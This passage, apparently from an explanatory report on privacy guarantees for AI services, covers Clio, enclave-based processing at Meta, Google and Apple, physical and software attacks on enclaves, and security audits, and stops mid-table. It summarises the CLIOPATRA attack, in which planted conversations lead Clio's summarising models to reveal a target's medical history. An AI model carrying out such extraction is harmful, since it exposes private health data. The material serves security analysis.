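A company that can't read conversations will still want to know what people use its product for. One way to find out is to have a model read them and report only general findings. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. The software then groups similar summaries, drops groups that come from too few people, and has a model describe each remaining group. Another model checks the descriptions for private information. An analyst sees, for instance, that many people ask for help with websites. Anthropic tested the method on a million Claude conversations and said it excluded organisations with zero-retention agreements.

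Clio sharply reduces what analysts see, and each step catches mistakes that an earlier one missed. But no step mathematically limits what a description can reveal about one person. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) tested how much this matters, using invented medical conversations. The attacker could add conversations to the data and read Clio's output, but knew only a target's basic demographic details and one symptom. The attack recovered the target's medical history in 39% of cases. The rate came close to 100% when some other models did the summarising and the attacker knew more about the target. The automated privacy check missed serious leaks.

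The attack requires someone to single out a target and get planted conversations into the same analysis, so the 39% figure is not the share of users exposed by Clio's published statistics. The attack does show that several imperfect filters in a row can fail together. Clio runs on conversations that Anthropic already holds, so it protects users from analysts and readers of the statistics, but not from Anthropic as a company.

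*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) presents a Google design that deals with both problems. A phone encrypts the data and attaches a list of the processing steps it permits. A key service running in an enclave releases the decryption key only to those steps, which also run in enclaves. There, a model sorts each item into a category, and only a table of counts comes out, protected by differential privacy, the mathematical limit on one record's influence. The system adds noise to the counts after the model has finished, so the limit holds even if the model sorts something wrongly or repeats a detail it should have left out. Google first used the system to learn what people do with Recorder, the voice-recording app on its Pixel phones.

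As with VaultGemma, the strength of the limit depends on ε and on what counts as one record. Suppose ε = 1 for each person in each report. The noise this requires typically changes a count of 50,000 people by only one or two, so the statistic remains useful. But if the company published such a report every week and the same person was in all of them, simply adding the weekly values would give ε = 52 for the year, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. Anyone checking a published ε should also check what period it covers.

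### Who answers for what nobody read

In their analysis of Meta's Incognito Chat, Christakis and Swire warn that a provider unable to read conversations can't moderate them in the usual way and may escape liability for harm it did not know about.

Much of the law depends on what a company knows. US companies must report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but they don't have to search for it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores users' content generally isn't liable for illegal material until it knows of it, though it is unsettled how far this applies to text a chatbot wrote. A company could therefore reduce its legal duties by making itself unable to see users' content.

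Records of what a company knew can matter greatly to people it has harmed. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If his chats had been sealed and had disappeared afterwards, the flags and messages might not have existed for his family to find.

Engineers who build these systems reply that a company can moderate without reading. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, argues that encryption, enclaves and attestation can support strong safeguards without making routine human access the default. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that works on this and so has an interest in the argument, but the two monitoring systems of 2026 show that automated detection without routine human reading is possible. The argument doesn't fully answer Christakis and Swire, because moderation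 also includes correcting the software's mistakes, and Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

Another reply is that somebody else can hold the evidence. In Gogia's summary of the August proposals, OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert, while Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate for itself. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. Gogia adds that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer. A bank's security department can take that on, but an individual using a sealed chatbot has no such department and may be the person planning the harm or suffering it. Incognito Chat relies on users to report messages, which works when an answer is offensive but not when the user doesn't recognise the danger.

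The liability half of the argument is weaker, because a court can judge a product without knowing what its maker knew about one conversation. If a sealed chatbot encourages self-harm, and tests on the same version reproduce the behaviour, the design may be at fault. New EU rules on product liability, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly include software and don't require the injured person to prove negligence. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. However, the company has to disclose only evidence it has. The injured person may still need to show what the chatbot said, and disclosure won't help if neither the company nor the user kept the conversation.

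## Judging what an operator who owns the machines can do

Every safeguard that relies on an enclave works only if the enclave can keep secrets from the machine's owner. Chip makers developed server enclaves mainly for companies that rent computers, such as a bank that wants to keep its cloud provider's administrators out of its records. The bank writes the software and the provider owns the machines, so each controls only part of the system. In Private Processing, the enclave has to keep out Meta, which owns the machines, employs the technicians and writes the software.

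Meta quotes an industry definition under which an enclave hides data even from the infrastructure's owner and "anyone else with physical access to the hardware". It adds that the guarantees depend on the chip vendors' threat models, which define the attackers and methods their products are meant to withstand. AMD, which makes Meta's processors, leaves physical attacks out of its threat model. Buyers can easily get the impression that enclaves do withstand such attacks. For example, RAND's guide to the subject repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that looks after digital assets, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

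### Physical attacks published in 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that disprove this claim for common server chips. All three require someone to attach equipment to the server. Together they affect both the older DDR4 server memory and the current DDR5.

| Attack | Chips affected | What the researchers obtained | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 | A key that signs attestations | Under $1,000 |
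| Battering RAM | The same Intel generation, and AMD servers with DDR4 | Secrets from enclaves of both makes | About $50 |
| TEE.fail | Newer Intel Xeon generations and AMD servers, with DDR5 | Secret keys from enclaves of both makes, including attestation keys | Under $1,000 |

TEE.fail matters most for current services. According to The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025), some of the stolen attestation keys came from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Anyone with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave, and a phone that checks the signature will find it valid. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs, so that AI workloads could run without an enclave.

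The attacks exploit how current server chips encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that, until the encryption key changes, the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can tell when data repeats. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued them, partly because of their performance. A fix for servers would require new hardware, which *TEE Anchor* describes as unrealistic as of 2026.

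The chip makers mostly declined to treat the attacks as flaws. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, apparently its response to Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves unchanged the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Yet *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that AMD, Intel and Nvidia all promote enclaves for servers in remote places, where physical access is a leading threat. Moore, a security specialist it quotes, was surprised that Intel and AMD would call physical access "out of scope when it's the entire point".

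The vendors' position is reasonable for the bank, whose cloud provider guards the building and has a reputation to lose. It is much less helpful to someone relying on a custodial promise, because the company guarding the building is the one that promised it couldn't look. Vendors do sometimes fix flaws they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that required physical access and fell outside the company's threat model, but AMD released fixes in December 2025.

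### Attacks through the host's software

An operator also controls the software around the enclave. AMD designs its chips to withstand an untrustworthy host, but in 2026 researchers showed that this protection could fail too. Their attack, Fabricked, let a malicious host read the memory of AMD enclaves and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The attack worked through motherboard firmware that AMD treats as untrusted in its threat model because cloud providers control it.

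*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that does more lasting damage. Researchers extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, and each chip derives its attestation keys from that secret. A WhatsApp user's phone rejects chips with outdated firmware, but someone who holds a chip's root secret could presumably sign a report listing the latest version. AMD fixes the secret during manufacture, so an update can't replace it.

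AMD has released mitigations for other weaknesses of this type, including one that a malicious host could exploit, described in its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. Operators can also make mistakes in their own code, but they can usually correct those with an update. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes such mistakes by Meta.

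Side channels are harder to close. A side channel is indirect evidence of what a program is doing, such as its timing or the parts of memory it uses. TDXRay, a 2026 research project, reconstructed people's AI prompts word for word from an encrypted Intel machine without breaking the encryption. AMD, in a document also titled *TDXRay*, classes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope for its own chips, and advises developers to write programs whose behaviour doesn't depend on secret data. That is standard practice for short cryptographic routines, but a language model's software is far larger and handles private text at every step.

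AMD's *SNPeek* gives a similar answer about a toolkit for measuring side channels on AMD enclaves, and points to new protections in the company's Zen 5 processors. One of these protections hides encrypted memory from the host, but it did not stop TEE.fail from extracting keys on AMD machines, because the attacker read the memory hardware directly.

### The weaknesses Meta concedes

Meta is fairly open in its white paper about what its hardware leaves exposed, including the unencrypted GPU memory and links described earlier. As obstacles to intercepting the data, it cites the packaging, the speed of the connections, the lack of commercial interception equipment, and the fact that the GPU locks its memory during events such as a reset. Meta is considering Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which can encrypt the links.

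The lack of commercial equipment is the weakest of these defences, because attackers may be able to build their own. TEE.fail describes an attack device built from off-the-shelf electronics. The same approach may not work on the GPU connections, which are much faster than a server's main memory, and none of the 2025 attacks read GPU memory directly. Still, this defence could fail without any change to the system if suitable equipment goes on sale.

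Meta says it defends against physical attacks on the host machine by encrypting the enclave's main memory, applying standard physical security at its data centres, watching for new hardware and logins, and using the relay and anonymous tokens so that an intruder can't target a particular user. TEE.fail weakens the memory encryption. The physical security and monitoring protect users from a thief or a rogue technician, but Meta controls both, so users can't rely on them for protection against Meta.

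The white paper's list of attackers has the same gap. It covers dishonest insiders, outside suppliers and malicious users, but not Meta acting as a company. The design's transparency log is meant to expose any attempt by Meta to run altered software, but nothing comparable would expose a decision by Meta to alter the machines.

When reporters asked about TEE.fail, Meta replied that WhatsApp's system has protections that would stop attackers from impersonating its servers. It didn't dispute that attackers could extract secrets from the AMD enclave, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Meta may have been referring to its list of authorised machines, which it enters in the public log. A key stolen from one of Meta's own machines would be on that list, unlike a key stolen from a chip bought elsewhere.

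### Chip makers and relays

When the operator makes the chip, the same company runs the service and vouches for it. *OpenPcc* argues that this undermines Apple's original Private Cloud Compute servers, because a flaw or a dishonest insider at Apple could defeat the protection and no one outside the company could tell. The paper criticizes Google's AI processors for the same reason. However, its comparison table gives Google the highest rating for separating the two roles, perhaps because Google's ordinary processors come from AMD.

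Apple has an outside observer present when it checks servers at the data centre, which is a partial safeguard. The observer can confirm that nobody has added parts to a server since it left the factory. The 2025 attacks involved this kind of tampering. But an observer can't see whether a chip's designer built a hidden function into it.

A chip maker that doesn't run the service is less able to spy on users. AMD could in principle certify a fake enclave as genuine, but it doesn't receive WhatsApp users' messages, so it would need Meta's help or access to Meta's network.

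The relay, which Fastly runs, is supposed to prevent anyone from directing a particular user to a compromised machine. Meta considers the possibility that a compromised relay could send one person's traffic to malicious enclaves, and answers that the relay can't open the requests because only Meta's gateway holds the private key. This is a good defence against Fastly acting alone, but not against Fastly and Meta together. Fastly also distributes the keys that phones use to check their anonymous tokens, so both protections that hide a user's identity depend on the same outside company. If the two companies colluded, they could identify users and choose which machine each one reached, though they would still have to break an enclave to read anything.

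### Orders from a government

When an enclave protects the data, a court order for stored records may produce nothing useful. A government may therefore demand a key or a change to the software.

Courts and governments have ordered companies to hand over encryption keys and to help bypass their own security. In 2013, a US court ordered Lavabit, an encrypted email service, to surrender the private key that protected all its users' connections, although investigators were interested in only one account. The owner eventually complied and closed the service. In 2016, a US judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI open a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. In early 2025, according to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to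 encrypted iCloud backups. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from users in Britain.

A secret order to change an enclave's software would be difficult to carry out under Apple's or Meta's design. Users' devices refuse software that isn't in the log, so the altered version would have to appear there, and researchers could eventually discover what it did. But the protection is only as independent as the log. Apple keeps its own, while Cloudflare keeps Meta's. Under Meta's design, phones accept a version if Cloudflare has signed it, so a government with power over both companies could have a version approved without a public entry. A gap in the serial numbers might reveal this. Meta, Cloudflare, Fastly and AMD are all American companies, so one government could send orders to all four.

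Non-targetability gives a company an argument against a court order. If the company can't single out a suspect, it can comply only by putting every user at risk, which a judge may find disproportionate, though the judge in the Lavabit case did not. An order to tamper with the machines would be worse for users than an order to change the software, because tampering would leave nothing in the log.

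Other people may also be able to use the access that a company builds for the authorities. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, cites the example of the Salt Typhoon hackers in *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025). They got deep into US telephone networks by compromising the systems used for wiretapping.

### The case against equating enclaves with end-to-end encryption

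Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the privacy of Incognito Chat as "similar to how end-to-end encryption means no one can read your conversations". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, disputes this kind of comparison. In its article of 18 September, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) explain that end-to-end encryption provides a mathematical guarantee that the company running a messaging service can't read the messages. They are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the phone. When the AI runs on a company's server, the company offers an enclave instead of a mathematical guarantee, and they question whether that solves the problem.

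An article about WhatsApp by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, explains the argument in more detail. A user can trust an AI service with confidential messages only if three things are true at once: nobody can copy data off the machine, the machine runs the expected software, and the user can check its state remotely. All three ultimately depend on secrets built into the hardware. These secrets are a poor defence against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware and plenty of time. In this case, Meta itself would be that attacker, and a government could also compel it to become one.

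*AI Assistants*, an article by researchers who study AI in encrypted messaging, concludes more moderately that enclaves are a significant improvement on letting the operator process readable text, but not a replacement for end-to-end encryption. Of the methods it discusses, only computing on encrypted data is as confidential as end-to-end encryption.

The critics are right that Private Processing differs from ordinary WhatsApp messaging. If Meta took apart every server that relays ordinary WhatsApp messages, it would find only encrypted text, because the keys are on users' phones. Private Processing puts readable text inside a machine in Meta's building. The difference grows with the amount of data. Green notes in *The future of Siri* that what Apple calls "context" for its assistant is "the raw data of your life", drawn from all of a person's apps.

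### How defenders reply

Defenders of enclaves usually compare them with existing chatbots, whose stored conversations are open to subpoenas and emergency requests, as *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out. A dishonest operator can read an ordinary chatbot's conversations with a database query, but would need an expensive physical attack to read those in an enclave. That is a large gain for someone who would otherwise confide in an ordinary chatbot, but the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to send encrypted family messages to an AI is with not sending them at all.

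*Trustworthy privacy for AI*, which compares Apple's and Meta's systems, points out that an app that asks Apple's AI to summarise a passage already has the text and could have uploaded it to any server. End-to-end encryption similarly depends on the app at each end not leaking messages. But outsiders can take an app apart and watch what it sends from their own phones, while they can't inspect a server in the operator's building.

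*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* replies that security isn't all or nothing. Cryptography also rests on assumptions, some of which have turned out to be false, and even the widely used cipher AES has no proof of security, only a long record of resisting attack. But AES has held up much better than server enclaves, which researchers have repeatedly broken. The article is more persuasive when it suggests using devices from several manufacturers, so that a hidden flaw in one isn't enough to expose the data.

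Non-targetability works best against a small conspiracy. Suppose that tampering with enough machines to read most users' messages took 50 people, each with an independent 2% chance of telling a reporter or a regulator. The chance that at least one of them did would be:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Two people tampering with one machine would run only about a 4% risk of exposure. They would see only the requests that reached that machine, provided the operator did not deliberately route chosen requests to it. These figures are invented, and employees under a secret court order may be much less likely to talk. Still, the example suggests why a company would struggle to keep mass surveillance through enclaves secret, even with cheap equipment.

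Binding a service to listed machines also helps, mainly against outsiders. *TEE Anchor* presents an approach in which an organisation endorses its own machines, so users can reject a false enclave that runs on a key stolen elsewhere. This does little against the organisation itself, which decides what to endorse. Public logs constrain only the operator's choice of software. Even *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, which strongly defends Meta's design, calls the design's verifiable transparency "still partial". The article also notes that the design makes personalised advertising harder. Because Meta earns its money from advertising, its acceptance of this loss is some evidence that it intends to keep its word.

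### Which promise survives which adversary

The table assumes a design like Apple's or Meta's, with a public log that users' devices enforce.

| Adversary | Strongest promise that survives | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An employee or administrator who can't reach the machines | The operator cannot look | No unfixed flaw in the chip or the software |
| A technician acting alone at a machine | The operator could not look undetected, at best | The company's own monitoring |
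| The company, by changing the software | The operator could not look undetected | Outsiders who read what the log lists |
| The company, by tampering with its machines | The operator will not look, unless outside observers inspect the hardware | The company's honesty, and staff who would speak up |
| A chip maker that doesn't run the service | The operator cannot look | No collusion between the two companies |
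| A chip maker that also runs the service | The operator will not look | The honesty of the chip's design |
| A relay that colludes with the operator | The operator cannot read messages, but it can learn who sent them | An unbroken enclave |
| A government that orders a software change | The operator could not look undetected | A log-keeper that the order doesn't reach |
| A government that orders tampering with the machines | None | |

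Unlike Meta, the imaginary health company rents its servers, which gives it one advantage. Its staff can't touch the machines. The cloud host can, but it didn't write the software and has little reason to want the profiles. Reading them through a physical attack should therefore require both companies to cooperate. However, an ordinary attestation doesn't show where the server is. A server of the same model in the health company's own office would produce an equally genuine one. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes additional evidence of which data centre an enclave is running in. With that evidence, and with software that outsiders have examined, the company could tell subscribers that it cannot see their profiles without its cloud host's help.

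## Reading an audit of a custodial promise

Few of the health assistant's subscribers could examine its enclave software themselves, so most would have to rely on auditors. How much an audit report proves depends on what the auditors could see, how long they had, and what their client didn't ask them to look at.

Meta hired two security firms to examine WhatsApp's Private Processing system while it was still in development. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents the review by Trail of Bits, and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) presents NCC Group's review of the feature that summarises messages. Both final reports are dated 26 August 2025. Google hired NCC Group to review Private AI Compute. NCC Group announced that work in its *Public Report* (2025) on 11 November, and Anderson and colleagues wrote the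 full account.

| | Trail of Bits on WhatsApp | NCC Group on WhatsApp | NCC Group on Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Meta | Meta | Google |
| When did they work? | February 2025, with checks of fixes in April and May | First half of 2025 | April to September 2025 |
| How much effort? | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 days on fixes | 115 person-days | 100 person-days, 15 of them on the public report |
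| What could they see? | All the source code, and working machines | Source code, with some tests in development environments | Selected code and documents, and demonstrations by Google |
| What did they find? | 28 issues, 8 of high severity | 21 issues | 11 issues, none above medium risk |
| What happened next? | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks | All 11 marked "Reported" |
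| What did they leave out? | Physical attacks, chip firmware, Fastly's and Cloudflare's software | Outside companies' services, and code that Meta's software depends on | The AMD-based enclave platform, and the phone apps |

Issue counts are a poor way to compare the systems, because most of the serious flaws in WhatsApp's system concerned how Meta used AMD's enclaves, and the Google review excluded the AMD-based platform.

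### How a valid attestation could accompany a broken promise

Hess and colleagues confirmed much of what Meta says about its system. They found no indication that Meta could see user data during processing or that the system kept it afterwards, and the WhatsApp app would not connect to enclaves that showed evidence of tampering. But they found ways to tamper with an enclave without leaving such evidence. Trail of Bits later drew four lessons from the review, each based on a high-severity flaw that Meta has since fixed.

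One flaw was that the enclave loaded a settings file after the chip had taken the measurement. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have altered the file to make the enclave run extra code that could copy out every message. The attestation would still have been valid, because the measured software hadn't changed. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of settings, with short values of simple characters.

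The tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system caused a similar problem. The host supplies these tables when the enclave starts, and the measurement didn't cover them. A false table could have described a nonexistent device and given it access to the enclave's memory, including messages and keys. Meta's new startup software checks the tables against a fingerprint included in the measurement.

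The phone also took the firmware's version number from the attestation, which the firmware itself fills in. It required a minimum version because researchers have shown how to extract keys from older ones, but compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version. AMD also puts the version in the certificate for each chip's signing key, where the firmware can't change it, and phones now check it there.

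Phones didn't yet send the nonce described earlier, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have kept impersonating it. The break-in didn't have to happen in Meta's data centre, because phones accepted any genuine AMD chip. Meta added the nonce to fix this.

Trail of Bits attributes these problems to gaps in how Meta built and deployed the system, not to a fundamental flaw in enclaves, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes. It also thinks Meta would have found many of the issues if it had tested what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input. A small health company that rents standard enclaves could easily have similar gaps, and its attestations would still look perfect.

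### What Meta fixed and what it left

By the final report, Meta had resolved six of the eight high-severity issues and all four medium-severity issues. Of the other 16, which were low-severity or informational, it had resolved six, partly resolved two and left eight unresolved.

In one of the two partly resolved high-severity issues, phones didn't check whose chip had signed an attestation. Signing keys from compromised AMD chips were freely available online, and the app would have accepted them. Meta now publishes a fingerprint of each authorised chip's certificate in Cloudflare's log. Hess and colleagues point out that outsiders still can't check whether a listed chip is intact. Meta considers the protection sufficient for now and plans to add cryptographic proof of each machine's identity.

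The other was that outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave software from its source code. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the published source gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Its fingerprint will then match the one in the log, which shows that the running program was built from the source a researcher read. Without a reproducible build, a company could publish harmless source code and run something else. Meta has moved more of its system to open-source components and keeps stricter records of what goes into each build, but its enclave software was still not fully reproducible at the end of the review.

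An issue rated low severity can still bear directly on the promise. In some error cases, the WhatsApp app could record the enclave's response in logs on the phone's side of the system. Meta engineers with the right permissions could read these logs, and Meta kept some of the data for up to 90 days. Hess and colleagues rated this low severity and listed it as unresolved. Meta replied that it relies on code review and collecting as little data as possible. Those may be good precautions, but they are only evidence that Meta will not look at the data, whereas the promise is that it cannot.

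Other issues that Meta left open would have helped an insider narrow down who sent a request. Meta has roughly 100 regional entry points to its network, and an engineer who could change the routing and read the logs might match requests to people in one region. The length of an encrypted reply could also reveal something about its content. Meta judged such attacks difficult and said it would keep working on the issues.

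It helps to check an audit's detailed list of fixes as well as its summary, because the two can disagree. The executive summary says that Meta had resolved three issues that would have kept researchers from identifying all the software in use. The appendix lists one of the three as unresolved and gives Meta's reasons for leaving it. Trail of Bits also wrote in a 2026 article that Meta had patched all of the "several vulnerabilities" that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. That phrase may refer to a narrower group of issues, but someone who read only the article could miss that two high-severity issues were only partly resolved.

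### A flaw that the auditors did not find

In 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led a formal analysis of the protocols that tie an attestation to an encrypted connection. None of the seven methods the team tested prevented relay attacks, in which a phone verifies a genuine enclave but encrypts its data for a malicious machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Meta's Private Processing among the affected systems. The flaw has an official severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar notes in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the extensive review by Trail of Bits did not find these attacks, and that the vendors have acknowledged them.

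One of the seven methods was the nonce that Meta added after the audit. A draft by Sardar for the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, cites Meta's white paper as the source for this method. The public documents were apparently enough for an outsider to find a weakness that auditors with full access had missed.

The danger to WhatsApp users may be smaller than the score suggests. According to *TEE Anchor*, when the attestation also covers the server's certificate, a relay attack can succeed only after a private key leaks from the enclave or from the components it depends on. Meta's attestation includes a hash of the enclave's public key, so its design seems to meet this condition. However, the physical attacks of 2025 did extract keys from enclaves.

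Hess and colleagues were right to mark the reuse of attestations as resolved, since an attacker could no longer present an old one. But that status covers only the problem the auditors described. In April 2026 Trail of Bits recommended a stronger method for new systems, which ties the attestation to a value derived from the whole opening exchange between phone and server.

### NCC Group's review of WhatsApp summaries

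Meta asked NCC Group to judge seven assurances, and Bakos Lang and colleagues assessed each separately. They confirmed from the source code that only the user can start a summary and that the service keeps no user data afterwards. They found no way to use the data for another purpose, and confirmed that the software keeps it private.

Their other conclusions are conditional. Attacks on a chosen user are infeasible as long as Meta doesn't collude with a company such as Fastly or Cloudflare. The system relies mainly on AMD's and Nvidia's technology to enforce its guarantees, and that technology is fairly new and has an "imperfect" record. To make the system fully verifiable, Meta would have to open-source every file and cover them all by attestation. Until then, users must trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in the closed parts, and to keep tight control of the keys that sign its software.

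The reviewers also considered hardware attacks infeasible if the log listed the authorised machines, partly because the attacks they had in mind required custom tools and advanced skills. Other researchers published cheap physical attacks that autumn, within months of the review. These attacks worked differently, but they made the review's confidence about hardware look less justified.

NCC Group and Trail of Bits examined the same system in the same months, but their results differed. NCC Group found that the host could have given the enclave extra network connections through which private data might escape. That problem isn't among Trail of Bits' 28 findings. Both firms apparently noticed that Meta could have kept running old enclave software with known flaws indefinitely, a problem Meta then fixed. NCC Group counted it among its three most notable findings, while Trail of Bits rated it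 informational, its lowest rating. Severity ratings are therefore partly a matter of opinion, and a single audit by a competent firm can miss problems that another firm would find.

### How much NCC Group had to take on trust at Google

NCC Group's review of Google's system relied more on Google's word. The reviewers lacked the permissions to check that a crash wouldn't write users' data to a file, so Google shared a screen, made three programs crash and showed that no such file appeared. Anderson and colleagues write that they also had to trust Google's internal tools and its claim that error messages never contain private data. Google said that only those three programs handle users' data in readable form, but the reviewers couldn't feasibly confirm this. They only lightly checked more than 370 connections to other internal services.

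The audit found no obvious deception or serious weakness, but it also found that only Google and auditors it gives internal access could check whether parts of the system had been compromised.

The status "Reported" means NCC Group told Google about an issue, and doesn't show whether Google fixed it. Google said it was working on the findings. One finding was that timing might reveal who sent a request, particularly when few people were using the system. Google replied that the system's many users make this difficult in practice.

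### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

Meta and Google paid for these audits, chose their scope and supplied most of the information. An auditor who depends on such clients has some reason to be gentle, but a security firm's reputation depends on finding flaws, and both of Meta's auditors reported serious ones. It is also hard to see who else could have done the work, since outsiders without access to Meta's code would have had little chance of discovering the unmeasured settings file.

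The client's control over publication may matter more. Trail of Bits made its WhatsApp report public at Meta's request. NCC Group gave Google private reports on the detailed reviews, and the public document summarises them alongside Google's comments. If the health company commissioned three audits and published only the best, subscribers would have no way to know. They should ask how many audits the company has had and whether it has published each in full.

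### What an audit says about the next version

Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that Meta was still developing the code they reviewed, so the version at launch might differ. Meta has since added Incognito Chat, about nine months after the two final reports, which covered message summaries.

In its 2025 audit, NCC Group judged that nobody could intercept data on the links between graphics processors, because each model ran on a single processor. It warned that a future version with several processors could be vulnerable, though it thought an attack improbable. Meta's latest white paper says some uses require several processors, which brings in the unencrypted links described earlier. The audit's conclusion on this point therefore doesn't cover those uses.

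Phones stop accepting an approved version of the enclave's base software after three weeks, so Meta has to renew its approval about 17 times a year. Suppose that each renewal brought a new version and that each new version had a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw. The chance of at least one such flaw within a year would be:

1 − 0.98^17 ≈ 29%

The 2% figure is invented, and many updates would also remove flaws. But an audit becomes weaker evidence as the software changes, even if the auditors did excellent work and the company is honest.

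An outsider can confirm that an audit's conclusions still apply by checking that the software's measurement hasn't changed. To make this possible, the auditors must identify the exact version they examined, as Anderson and colleagues do for an open-source library in Google's system. If the software has changed, someone has to review at least the differences. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta set a firm limit on how long it can wait before releasing new software for inspection. If Meta has to keep a security fix secret for longer, they suggest that an independent reviewer examine the change and publish the result.

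### Checks that continue after the auditors leave

Apple offers outsiders the most extensive tools. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment that runs the server software on an ordinary Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can list the published versions, check that the transparency log is consistent, and download, run and modify a version. Apple has also published the source code of some important parts, including the filter on the servers' own logs and the program on the user's device that enforces the transparency log check.

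According to Fortune (2024), Apple began offering rewards for flaws in the system in October 2024. The maximum depends on what a researcher can demonstrate:

| Result | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Running any code, with any privileges, through a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
| Remotely getting at users' request data outside the protected system | $250,000 |
| Getting at such data from a privileged position in the network | $150,000 |
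| Running software that the attestation doesn't cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure caused by a configuration mistake | $50,000 |

These rewards are large, comparable to what Apple pays for flaws in the iPhone's software. Apple gave outside auditors and selected researchers early access to its inspection tools, but didn't name them or report any findings in its announcement. Apple has made inspection possible, but only published results could show whether researchers searched thoroughly and found nothing, or hardly searched.

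WhatsApp's optional in-app report could reveal, for example, that a phone had accepted software that isn't in the public log, but it covers only that phone's connections. Google's Pixel phones list requests to Private AI Compute in their network logs. Users can see from these logs that the phone sent requests to the service, but not which software handled them.

The best-documented discoveries from published material have come from people who investigated on their own initiative. Sardar's team found the relay attacks, and the outside review of smaller providers described earlier found a remote login in Redpill's enclaves. Such scrutiny is still patchy. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of AI service security and found that researchers test defences on real commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks. It also found that customers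 can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without the provider's cooperation. The health assistant's subscribers therefore can't add an enclave or a log themselves and can only check what the company has chosen to build.

### A company that lists its own gaps

A small company, sol pbc, makes a journal app called solstone. The app can run its AI model on the user's own computer, and the company also offers the same model in enclaves it rents from Microsoft. On 18 November 2026 the company published a white paper on this service, with an unusually frank list of what the service lacks (jer and extro, 2026, *confidential processing*).

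The service does well on some important points. The user's device checks the evidence from the AMD processor and the Nvidia graphics processor, and sends nothing if any check fails. The values the device accepts are part of the app's open-source code, so the company can't change them without releasing a new version to everyone. The enclave has no remote login. It also signs a statement tied to the live connection, which is similar to the method Trail of Bits recommends.

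The company's list of gaps includes these:

- The model's software keeps saved data from recent prompts until newer data displaces it or the machine restarts. A separate store for pictures doesn't keep different users' data apart.
- No public log outside the company's control records which software it has approved.
- Nothing in the evidence shows that a machine belongs to the company, or where it is.
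- No relay hides the user's network address, and the company's systems see the user's credential at each connection.
- The user's device doesn't check AMD's list of revoked certificates.

It plans to fix the saved data in its next release but gives no date for the other four gaps. Several of these gaps resemble problems that the auditors found in WhatsApp's system, so a published audit of one service can help a reader question another service.

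The company also disclosed that its previous enclave software had two security flaws. A new version fixes both, but the old one is still in use while people update their apps. Even an up-to-date app may connect to the old version, whose attestation would still be valid.

Anyone can rebuild the software from the company's public recipe, but no independent party has yet done so or audited the design. The company plans to arrange both after closing the gaps it knows about. This order saves the auditors from reporting known problems, but until then, paying customers have to rely on the company's own review. Meta's auditors, by contrast, found serious flaws before launch, when no user's messages were at risk.

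A company's published list of known gaps is good evidence of candour, and customers can learn from it what the service doesn't protect them from. The list can't include problems the company hasn't noticed. A competitor that publishes no such list may have just as many gaps, or more.

### Evidence for and against the health assistant's claims

An auditor would have to break the single promise on the health company's front page into claims that evidence could support or refute. The table adapts the assurances that NCC Group judged for WhatsApp and adds claims about training, stored profiles and the model's answers, which matter for a service that retains information about its users for a long time.

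| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
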